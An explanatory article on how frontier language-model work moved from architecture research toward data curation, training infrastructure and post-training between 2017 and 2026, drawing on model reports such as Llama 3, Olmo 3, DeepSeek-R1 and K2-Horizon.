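# The shift of frontier AI work from architecture research to data, infrastructure and post-training, 2017 to 2026

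## How language models are built and what is said to have shifted

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. A small number of companies and institutes, called frontier laboratories, train the most capable ones, and their work changed a good deal between 2017 and 2026. According to a common account, researchers used to compete by inventing better network designs and now compete by preparing better data, running bigger training jobs and training models further after the long first stage. The blogger tw93 makes a strong version of this claim in *LLM Training Demystified*, writing that pretraining, that first stage, no longer separates the best models of 2026 and that the differences between them increasingly come from later training.

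Judging that account takes some knowledge of how people make these models, and some care about what "shift" means.

### The stages of building a model

Most laboratories only outline how they build their models. The Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything, including the data, the code, and the model after each stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one of its model families this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, covers the same stages for a model trained on far more chips.

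Builders start from an architecture, the design of the network. Olmo 3 and Beam are both Transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one and mixes in information from them. The adjustable numbers in the layers are called parameters, and the larger Olmo 3 has 32 billion. At this stage, builders try variants on small models, look for designs that stay stable in training, and pick dimensions that suit their chips. The Olmo team kept most of its previous design but doubled the length of text the model handles in pretraining, to 8,192 tokens. Reflection's engineers chose a mixture of experts for Beam. It has 501 billion parameters, but a router selects 8 of 256 "experts" in a layer for each token, so only about 23 billion parameters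 are used per token.

Data curation means collecting text, extracting it from web pages and PDFs, removing duplicates, filtering out junk and deciding how much of each kind to include. Reflection began with 245 billion raw web pages, and removing exact copies left 97 billion documents. Its staff found that the usual quality filters would have thrown out 80 to 88% of the tokens in the mathematics, science and code pages they wanted to keep, so they sorted pages by subject first and filtered each subject by its own rules. The final mixture of web and non-web text held 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, some of which the team repeated to reach 23.8 trillion.

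The next stage is pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token and the software compares the prediction with the real text, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens. The human work is largely engineering: splitting one model across hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), recovering from crashes, and watching for sudden jumps in error. Olmo 3's main run took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, including restarts. tw93 mentions a worse failure, in which a single GPU computes wrong values without raising an error. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

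Mid-training continues in the same way on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. The Olmo team used 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, questions with answers, and worked reasoning, followed by a batch of long documents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 100 to 500 billion tokens as typical and describes mid-training as preparation for reinforcement learning. It cites the OctoThinker experiment, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe produced strong gains on a Qwen model and failed entirely on a Llama model. The guide attributes the difference to the reasoning-heavy text in Qwen's mid-training, not to size or architecture.

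Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The Olmo team first fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a task and an automatic check, such as a unit test, determines the reward. Staff write or generate the tasks, build the checkers and run many short experiments. Ettinger and colleagues say they had to try several settings at each step because the theory is less developed than for pretraining, especially for reinforcement learning. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same stages in the same order.

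Evaluation runs alongside every other stage because each choice above needs a test, although most diagrams show it last. Small trial models score no better than chance on hard benchmarks, so the Olmo team measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer instead of whether it picked that answer. Reflection's staff tested each proposed change on a series of increasingly large models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and kept the change only if it helped reliably across sizes. An experiment like this, which swaps or removes one component, is called an ablation.

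### A short chronology

- 2017: Vaswani and colleagues publish the Transformer. It goes on to displace recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which process text one token after another.
- 2020: OpenAI trains GPT-3, a Transformer with 175 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues publish the first widely used scaling laws for language models, formulas that forecast a model's error from its parameters, data and compute.
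- 2022: Hoffmann and colleagues correct those laws with a model called Chinchilla. As Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, explain, the 2020 laws called for too little data, and builders do better to grow data and parameters equally.
- 2022: OpenAI's InstructGPT applies fine-tuning and human preferences to GPT-3. People prefer the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original, which is over a hundred times larger.
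- 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek-R1 bring in reasoning models, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out long chains of working before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities sped up at around this time, though heavier use of computing at the moment of answering arrived in the same months.
- Late 2026: Reinforcement learning has become a very large job of its own. Beam's took 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, against 6,144 for a little under four weeks of pretraining. Pretraining is also improving quickly again: Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

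In the last entry, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) interprets the same OpenAI figures as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for the larger GPT-4.5, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If that reading is right, the source of improvement moved away from pretraining and then partly back.

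### Loss, compute and compute-equivalent gain

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 1/8 after "I", then gives "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4. The negative natural logarithms of those numbers are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, 1.39, is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. Undoing the logarithm gives a perplexity of 4, meaning the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

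Loss is a limited measure of a model's capabilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. Loss is also hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) found that bits per byte, a version of loss measured per byte instead of per token, did not reliably predict how well its models would perform after post-training.

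Training compute is the amount of arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual rule of thumb, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also uses, is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore needs 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10), or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The same calculation for Beam's pretraining, counting only active parameters, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule counts useful arithmetic and ignores the chips' idle time. Beam's chips ran at 21% of their theoretical speed in pretraining. Doubling that figure would halve the training time and most of the cost without changing the FLOP count.

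Compute-equivalent gain measures an improvement in terms of compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe how to calculate it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Researchers train one model with compute C using the old method and another with the same C using the new technique, and compare their performance. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would have needed to match the better result. The gain is C′/C, so a technique that halves the compute needed has a gain of 2.

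Reflection's staff run nearly this calculation on every change to pretraining, reading C′ off a curve fitted to their baseline models. Suppose the curve is loss = 1 + (C / 10^20)^(−0.1), so the baseline's loss at 10^20 FLOP is 2.00. If a new data mixture lowers the loss to 1.95 with the same compute, the gain is 1.67, because the baseline would need 1.67 × 10^20 FLOP to reach that loss. The 2.5% drop in loss has the same effect as using two-thirds more compute, which is why laboratories care about differences that look trivial on a chart. Reflection disregards compute-efficiency changes below 5%, since random variation between runs can produce them.

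The size of a gain depends on the benchmark and the scale at which it is measured. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT's training improved instruction following by a factor of more than 3,900 but found no gain on many other language benchmarks. The extra training used about 0.3% as much compute as the original run. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number, because some techniques help far more in a large run than in a small one. These scale-dependent improvements make it risky to estimate a frontier laboratory's gains from small experiments.

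### Effort, gains and the public record

People who speak of a shift may be making a claim about effort, that laboratories moved staff time, money and computing from one kind of work to another. They may be making a claim about gains, that models now improve for different reasons than before. Or they may be making a claim about the public record, that laboratories now publish different things. An invented laboratory with 100 technical staff shows how much these claims can differ.

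| Work over one year | Staff | Compute-equivalent gain | Papers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 70 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Data | 20 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Architecture | 10 | 1.5 | 6 |

This laboratory looks like an infrastructure laboratory by headcount and an architecture laboratory by its papers. Measured by compute-equivalent gain, data contributed the most and the 70 infrastructure engineers contributed nothing.

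But those 70 people spent the year getting training to run stably on ten times as many chips, so the laboratory's next model is trained with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^24. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a measure called effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the efficiency gain. If the gains from data and architecture multiply, the efficiency gain is 4.5-fold and effective compute rises 45-fold, with the tenfold increase in training compute as the largest single factor. There is no agreement on how much of that tenfold increase to credit to the engineers and how much to whoever paid for the chips.

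If management bans architecture papers the following year because rivals read them, the number published falls from six to none, even though the same ten people are still doing the same work.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) suggest that model research in general has probably contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, and only secondarily by saving compute. As models and clusters grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes too slow. Much architecture and systems work aims to make training possible at larger scales despite these problems. A ranking by compute-equivalent gain at one fixed size would miss most of that contribution. The amount of attention a topic gets is also a poor guide to its importance. Raschka calls pretraining "boring" next to reinforcement learning, but still expects some of the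 gains to come from dull decisions, such as how much code to include in the training data.

Different kinds of evidence test different claims. Budgets, staff numbers, compute allocations and interviews help show where effort goes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company divides its compute. Chip time, however, is very limited evidence of how researchers spent their own time. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days of base training and 9 of post-training, but Ettinger and colleagues note that most of that time went to applying a recipe they had already worked out on smaller models.

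Only controlled experiments can show which component produced a gain, and only at the scale tested. A record of loss over time can show when base models improved, but not whether the improvement came from data, architecture or compute. Benchmark scores of finished models reflect every stage at once. Flat loss combined with rising scores does hint that the gains came from post-training, which is in effect what thezvi infers about 2023 to 2025.

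Papers and model reports are a direct test of the claim about the public record but weaker evidence for the other two claims, because laboratories have commercial reasons for what they leave out. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, technical reports mention mid-training but rarely explain how its data is built, filtered and weighted. The evaluation organisation METR had privileged access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

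## What model reports from 2018 to 2026 say the builders changed

Laboratories often release a model with a technical report that compares it with their previous one. Read in order of date, these reports show what builders thought worth changing. However, they are the builders' own accounts, and OpenAI, the best known of them, had largely stopped describing its changes by 2023.

### Each model beside its predecessor

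OpenAI's first three GPT models grew from 117 million parameters in June 2018 to 1.5 billion in February 2019 and 175 billion in May 2020. GPT-3 kept GPT-2's design except for changes to some attention patterns, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. The *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021) credits the models' increasing coherence to their growth and to "nothing with regards to the architecture", which is a slight overstatement. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, also emphasizes size. It describes GPT-3 as ten times larger than any earlier non-sparse model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) and reports that scaling up greatly improved the ability to pick up a task from a few examples.

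If the field moved away from architecture research, one of its leading laboratories had already done so by 2020, three years after the Transformer was introduced and well before reasoning models appeared.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, July 2024) lists three levers for building a good model: data, scale and managing complexity. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens, against 1.8 trillion for Llama 2, and cleaned the data more strictly. Training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 50 times as much as the largest Llama 2 and about 120 times as much as GPT-3. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the six-operations rule took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. To manage complexity, Meta avoided options that might destabilise a large run. It kept a standard dense Transformer instead of a mixture of experts, and chose simple post-training methods over reinforcement learning, which it considered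 less stable and harder to scale.

Llama 3 made only four architectural changes from Llama 2. Groups of attention heads share stored keys and values, a mask prevents attention between different documents in the same training sequence, the vocabulary is larger, and one constant in the position encoding is different. The larger vocabulary raised the average English token from 3.17 characters to 3.94, so the model could process 24% more text with the same compute.

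Meta's team attributed its gains mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale. This is useful as the builders' opinion, but comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3 cannot separate the causes, because data, compute and design details all changed between them. A team that keeps its architecture nearly fixed will also almost inevitably find that its gains came from other changes.

The effect of post-training is easier to isolate in DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the builders started from an existing base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. They kept its architecture and pretraining, so any gains R1 made over its predecessor came from post-training, largely from reinforcement learning, which Meta had chosen not to use six months earlier.

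The Allen Institute changed its model architecture more for OLMo 2 than for Olmo 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes changes to the architecture and training recipe meant to make training more stable, and a special data mix added at the end of the run. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues kept the tokenizer and nearly all the settings. Apart from longer training sequences, the main design change was limiting attention to a 4,096-token window in three of every four layers. They also built new datasets for every stage and a benchmark suite more than four times as large as the previous one. Two generations are limited evidence of a trend, but they are consistent with the common account that work shifted from architecture to data, infrastructure and post-training.

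The fullest open report of 2026 is probably *K2-Horizon*, from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team released six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, along with 380 checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), the logs of 58 training runs and 21.6 terabytes of data. It switched from a dense model, K2-V2, to a mixture of experts for the new flagship. The larger change may be in the data, as the team's pipelines generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, over 30 times as many tokens as GPT-3 trained on.

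The K2 Team also designed three new architectural components but used none of them in its flagship. Two appear only in a 36-billion-parameter model, and the third appears in four of the five smaller models. For three of its dense models, the team adopted the depth, width and attention-head settings of Alibaba's Qwen3. Trying new ideas in smaller models was sensible because a failure there would be a smaller loss, but it also suggests the team was less willing to take architectural risks with its flagship.

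Other laboratories kept redesigning their largest models. According to the bibliography of *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses one attention mechanism in 69 layers and another in 24. The subtitle of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), "Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence", points to efficiency and long inputs, which both depend partly on model design. The reports support the claim that many builders put architecture second, but not that architecture work stopped.

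### One data pipeline

Improving training data takes a long series of decisions, which Ettinger and colleagues describe in unusual detail for Olmo 3. The model's web text began as 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, ending in December 2024. Software first extracted the text from each page's HTML, which gave the team 252.6 billion documents.

Simple rules then removed most of the documents. The rules blocked known spam and adult sites and threw out pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A small classifier kept only pages in English. After this step, 38.8 billion documents remained.

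Deduplication took three passes. The first compared a fingerprint of each document's text and found that 67% were exact copies, leaving 12.8 billion documents. The second looked for near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different headers and footers, and left 9.8 billion. The third marked any string of 500 bytes or more that occurred repeatedly, much of it menus and page footers, and cut 14% of the remaining text but few whole documents. The team ended with 9.7 billion documents, about one in 26 of those it started with.

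For quality filtering, the team sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and scored each document with another small classifier. The classifier's examples of good text came from collections of instructions, explanations and chatbot conversations, so "quality" here partly means resemblance to a helpful answer. The team divided each topic into 20 tiers by score, which gave 480 buckets.

Mixing means choosing how much data to take from each bucket. The team trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, with a different mixture for each model. Its rule of thumb was five models per category, or about 120 models for 24 topics. For each benchmark task, the team then fitted a formula that predicts the score from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. One constraint was that no source should repeat more than about four to seven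 times.

When the builders tested the optimised web mixture on models with 1 billion parameters, average performance improved, but performance got worse on 13 of 54 tasks. They also repeated the better text within each topic more often. In one example, they discarded the bottom 40% of the text by quality and used the top 5% seven times.

The data sources kept changing while the team was choosing the mixture. Scientific PDFs, for example, were ready much later than the other sources. Rather than start again, the team froze its existing mixture, treated it as a single source, and worked out how much new data to add. The final 5.93 trillion tokens were 76% web pages, 14% PDFs, 7% code and 3% mathematical pages, plus small amounts of research papers and encyclopaedia text.

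Some of this work is hard to automate. Before filtering the PDFs for personal information, the team had to decide what counts. A name and an employer are harmless on a conference paper but not on a bank statement, so the team used human annotators to work out which kinds of document people mean to publish. Mid-training also needed a lot of trial and error. For mathematics alone, the researchers considered 25 data sources and kept five after running 80 short training tests.

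Meta's pipeline for Llama 3 followed much the same order. Its engineers removed all Markdown formatting because it hurt the performance of a model trained mainly on web text. They also deleted lines that recurred too often. They could see that this removed some good writing, but the resulting models scored better.

### Splitting one run across 16,384 chips

Llama 3's largest model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Each of Meta's GPUs had only 80 gigabytes of memory, and training also needs space for gradients and intermediate results. The engineers therefore had to split training across many GPUs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how they split it in four ways at once.

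- **Tensor parallelism** cuts each matrix of parameters into slices. Meta used 8 slices, one for each GPU in a server, because the slices exchange results inside every layer and need the fastest links.
- **Pipeline parallelism** divides the layers into groups, here 16, and passes each piece of work from one group to the next.
- **Data parallelism** runs the whole arrangement many times over on different text. Meta ran it 128 times in parallel and synchronised after every step.
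- **Context parallelism** cuts a long sequence into pieces. Meta did not need it for sequences of 8,192 tokens.

The engineers initially used 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. When they moved to sequences of 131,072 tokens, they split each sequence across 16 GPUs and reduced the parallel copies from 128 to 8. The total was still 16,384 GPUs (8 × 16 × 16 × 8), and each step still processed about 16 million tokens.

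In a pipeline, later groups of chips sit idle until the first pieces of work reach them, and earlier groups sit idle at the end. Meta gives the ratio of idle to useful time as (P − 1)/(V × M), where P is the number of groups, M is the number of pieces of work in flight, and V is the number of blocks of layers each group handles. If P and M are both 16 and each group handles one block, the ratio is 15/16, so the chips would be idle almost as long as they work. With four blocks per group, it falls to 15/64, or about 23%.

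The first and last groups also carry extra work, so the engineers removed one layer from each. That fits the model's unusual total of 126 layers, which is 16 groups of 8, less 2. The layer count looks like an architectural choice, but here it follows from the training infrastructure.

Meta's staff built one tool to estimate memory use and another to project speed, so they could compare layouts before trying them. They also found and fixed several numerical errors by comparing the loss under different layouts. Even after this work, the chips ran at 38 to 43% of their theoretical speed.

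There is no standard way to divide training across chips. *K2-Horizon* describes a flagship model trained without pipeline parallelism, because the team had found with its previous model that the idle time outweighed the memory savings. The team used tensor parallelism across the eight chips in each server and data parallelism between servers, and spread the model's experts over the same eight chips.

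### Keeping the run going

In 2022 Meta trained OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, on 992 GPUs. It published the engineers' logbook along with *OPT* (2022), which is rarely done, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of over 100 machines. For each manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested for faulty machines, isolated them and reloaded the last checkpoint. The researchers estimate there were also more than 70 automatic restarts. Sometimes the loss diverged, climbing instead of falling, so the engineers changed settings mid-run. They found, for example, that a tighter limit on the size of gradients helped.

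Other teams had similar trouble. *BLOOM* (2022) reports losing one or two GPUs a week. *LLM360 K2* (2025), an ancestor of K2-Horizon, describes training on 60 servers with four spares ready, because hardware problems came almost weekly. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes running 4,096 GPUs, which together accumulated over 11 years of use each day. Faulty chips did not always trigger an error, so every start-up began with a series of large test multiplications to find them.

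The failure rate rose again with Llama 3. Meta counted 466 interruptions to the job in 54 days, or about one every 2.8 hours. Forty-seven were planned, for maintenance and updates. The other 419 were unplanned and came about every 3.1 hours.

Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unplanned stops, GPU memory failures 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. (Meta's table gives the 148 as 30.1% of the total, but it is 35%.) In six cases a chip had silently computed wrong values. Individual chips rarely failed. The table's GPU category totals 268 failures, or about one per chip every nine years if all 16,384 chips ran throughout. But the chips work in lockstep, so one failure can stop them all.

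Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. At most about 130 hours were lost, an average of under 17 minutes per interruption to notice the fault, replace the machine, restart and redo the lost work. People could not do that by hand eight times a day for two months, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work. OPT-175B had needed at least 35 manual restarts with about a sixteenth as many chips, although the two reports may use different definitions of manual work.

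So Meta's engineers put their effort into software that would do the work for them. They shortened start-up and checkpointing, recorded every communication between chips so they could trace a hang, and wrote tools to find GPUs that were still working but slow, since one of those can hold up thousands of others. They also had to think about heat and power use. Midday heat changed training speed by 1 to 2%, and when all the chips paused or resumed together, the data centre's power draw could change suddenly by tens of megawatts.

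Training runs can go wrong mathematically as well as through hardware failures. K2-Horizon's flagship had repeated loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. A monitoring program checked the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run from a checkpoint when the loss stayed too high. The team had to go back further than the latest checkpoint in 40 cases. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens at 33.6 million tokens a step. That is more than Olmo 3's whole mid-training stage used.

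In one episode in *K2-Horizon*, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The run resumed from step 199,500 and kept spiking in nearly the same place, until a rollback to step 196,000 got it past. The problem then returned later in the run, which resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 worked. The engineers had deliberately set no limit on such loops, because they used repeated failure at one step as the signal for a person to step in and decide how far back to go.

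Meta's team, by contrast, saw few loss spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to step in because of a divergence. This is consistent with their having chosen the architecture for stability, but two runs at different laboratories can't prove that the choice was the cause.

### From ranked answers to automatic checks

Llama 3's post-training ran in six rounds. At the start of each round, annotators held conversations with the models, compared answers from two different models, and marked how strongly they preferred one, on a scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". They could then edit the better answer to improve it. Meta's researchers used all the rankings collected so far to train a reward model, a network that scores answers roughly as the annotators would.

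Next, the best current version of Llama generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score, which is called rejection sampling. They fine-tuned the model on these answers, along with synthetic examples for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data. For the largest models this took 8,500 to 9,000 training steps. They then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without using the reward model. They also averaged the parameters of several versions trained with different data or settings. The improved model generated answers for the next round.

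A model trained with this method generates most of its own training examples, which include its flaws. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, examples from early rounds had too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, so the researchers wrote rules to find and reduce them. They also adjusted the mix of subjects in every round. Overall, 53% of the fine-tuning examples were general English, 21% reasoning and tool use, and 15% code.

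DeepSeek replaced much of the human ranking with automatic checks. Its researchers first built R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no fine-tuning examples. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. The researchers therefore trained R1 in four steps.

1. They fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand "cold-start" examples of readable reasoning.
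2. They ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, the rewards at this point came only from fixed rules that check the answer, the format and whether the model keeps to one language.
3. The resulting model wrote many candidate solutions. The researchers kept the best, added material unrelated to reasoning, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples.
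4. They ran reinforcement learning again on all kinds of request, now with added rewards from networks trained on preferences.

According to the survey, fixed rules come first because they are the safer way to build up reasoning while it is still fragile, and the broader rewards become feasible only afterwards.

By late 2026 the training sequence included parallel branches. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five separate versions of its flagship, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when appropriate. Each version trained in its own environment, such as a simulated user or a search engine, and a program scored the results. The team then merged the five sets of parameters into one model, which took a few minutes. Tests of the merged model exposed gaps, including unfamiliar formats for agent software,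 and the team fixed them with a final round of fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens, more than the 300 billion used in all of GPT-3's pretraining.

These recipes do not transfer well, even between models in the same family. When the team applied its mathematics recipe to the smallest K2-Horizon model, the model's outputs became far less varied, and the team had to alternate between mathematics and coding instead. As with Olmo 3, much of the work is finding out what training a particular base model can withstand.

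### Counting contributors

Some reports list people by team. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names 20 core contributors and their roles under "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment". Although the team is named after a training method, ten of the 20 job titles include the word "data", among them human data operations manager, synthetic data, and data collection engineering co-lead. Three more are for infrastructure, and the other seven cover alignment, safety, code, model creativity, early fine-tuning and overall leadership.

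The K2-Horizon list covers the whole project.

| Workstream | Core contributors |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 11 |
| Mid-training data | 17 |
| Post-training data | 30 |
| Pretraining machine learning and infrastructure | 13 |
| Post-training machine learning and infrastructure | 17 |
| Diffusion training (for faster text generation) | 6 |
| Evaluation | 20 |
| Inference and integration | 12 |
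| Project management | 2 |
| Concept, design and leadership | 2 |

The rows have 130 entries in total but name only 77 different people. Zhengzhong Liu, one of the project's two leaders, appears under six headings. Thirty-five of the 77 people (45%) worked on data at some stage, compared with 28 in the two groups for machine learning and infrastructure.

There is no heading for architecture, but the team invented three components, whose designers presumably belong to the pretraining group of 13. Headings reflect how an organisation is divided up. Someone listed may have worked for two weeks or two years, and people outside the organisation, such as paid annotators, may not be listed at all. The counts are good evidence that data work occupied many people at this institute, but they are a poor measure of its share of the hours.

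### What never reaches the page

OpenAI named GPT-4's contributors but did not disclose the model's size, architecture, data or training method, so a comparison with GPT-3 like those in the Llama reports is impossible. Laboratories that release their models' parameters often withhold details too. Ettinger and colleagues complain that researchers study reinforcement learning using open models whose developers do not disclose the pretraining or mid-training data. This makes it hard to tell whether a gain came from the method or from test questions the model had already seen.

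The sample of model reports is skewed because the most detailed accounts come from a non-profit institute and a university, neither of which trains the strongest models. Companies with far more computing power and different incentives may divide their effort differently.

Published recipes also omit most of the experiments behind them. *K2-Horizon* lists the flagship's batch size, the amount of text it processes per step, as a single entry in a table. To choose it, the K2 Team tested two batch sizes on models of three widths with nine learning rates each, or 54 settings. Halving the batch clearly lowered the training loss, but on text the models had not seen, the benefit was about 1% or less, and at one width the result was very slightly worse. The team still chose the smaller batch. Most reports would print only the final number, and they usually leave out ideas that failed outright. The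 K2-Horizon training timeline also excludes the gaps between stages, when staff were preparing data and running ablations.

Page counts are also a poor measure of effort. K2-Horizon devotes about 69 of the 134 pages before its contributor list to data, and about 13 to post-training methods. But the K2 Team wrote at such length about its data pipelines because it believes open releases disclose that part of the work least often.

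## Architecture changes that reached large models after 2017

Flagship model designs changed a great deal, even though many builders were cautious about redesigning them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is the clearest case. It is still broadly a Transformer, but attention covers all the earlier text in only 24 of its 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The other 69 use a recurrent mechanism with a fixed-size memory. Each token uses less than 4% of the parameters, and the model has no position encoding.

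The laboratory put many new parts into a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which suggests it still thought architecture mattered. However, Raschka classes nearly all of them as efficiency measures. The exception is a new way of connecting layers, which lowers the loss slightly and makes training about 4% more expensive.

| Change | Origin | Some large models that use it | Main reason for adopting it |
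|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 1991; Google, 2017, for language models | DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K3 | Lower loss for the same training compute |
| Grouped-query attention | Google, 2023 | Llama 3, Hunyuan-TurboS | Cheaper inference |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 | Cheaper inference, longer context |
| Learned sparse attention | DeepSeek, 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Longer context |
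| Hybrids with linear recurrent layers | Several groups; linear attention dates from 2020 | Qwen3.5, Ling 2.5, Kimi K3 | Longer context, cheaper inference |
| New connections between layers | DeepSeek and Moonshot | DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 | Lower loss |

The last column does not list stability because stability is more often a reason to keep a design than to change it. For example, Meta avoided a mixture of experts for Llama 3 for this reason.

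### Mixture of experts

In a standard Transformer layer, attention is followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model, such as Reflection's Beam, replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert and selects the few highest-scoring ones, whose outputs are added together, weighted by score. Running only a few experts saves arithmetic, but the model needs enough memory for all of them, and tokens have to travel between the chips that hold them.

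Mixture of experts is perhaps the most widespread change to the Transformer. Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed the idea in 1991, and Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google applied it to large language models in January 2017, a few months before the Transformer was published.

In *When Architecture Becomes Infrastructure*, Yin (2026) finds that almost every flagship model is now a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 5.5% of its parameters on each token, Llama 4 Maverick 4.3% and Kimi K2.5 3.2%. Yin describes this share as still falling, but it rose to 3.7% in Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on each token (Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3*, 2026).

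Sparse models have their own ways of failing. The Russian company Yandex trained a model with 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a trial run in which the experts' outputs grew rapidly and the loss then jumped. Smaller models had not shown this problem. The engineers reproduced it with less compute by removing layers while keeping the full width. Two changes to the router failed to fix it, though they kept one that improved benchmark scores. Clipping large values hurt performance. An extra gating step combined with new connections between layers worked but slowed training by about 5%. In the end they added a small penalty for large expert outputs, which stopped the spikes with no measurable drawback. This is research on network design, but a company would probably classify it as work to keep a training run going.

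### The memory that attention needs

When a model generates text, each new token has to consult all the earlier ones. Each attention head (one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer) computes a query for the new token and compares it with a key for each earlier token. The better the match, the more of that token's value the head mixes in. Recomputing every key and value at every step would be wasteful, so the software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size is:

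bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value.

Llama 3's largest model has 126 layers, each with 128 query heads of size 128. If every query head had its own keys and values, stored at two bytes per number, each token would need 2 × 126 × 128 × 128 × 2 = 8,257,536 bytes of memory, or about 8.3 megabytes. A single conversation of 131,072 tokens would need about 1.08 terabytes, more than thirteen 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold.

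Grouped-query attention, which Ainslie and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets several query heads share one set of keys and values. Meta put 16 query heads in each group, which leaves 8 key-value heads. This shrinks the cache to 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token, or about 68 gigabytes for the same text. The query heads are somewhat less flexible, since all 16 in a group have to use the same keys.

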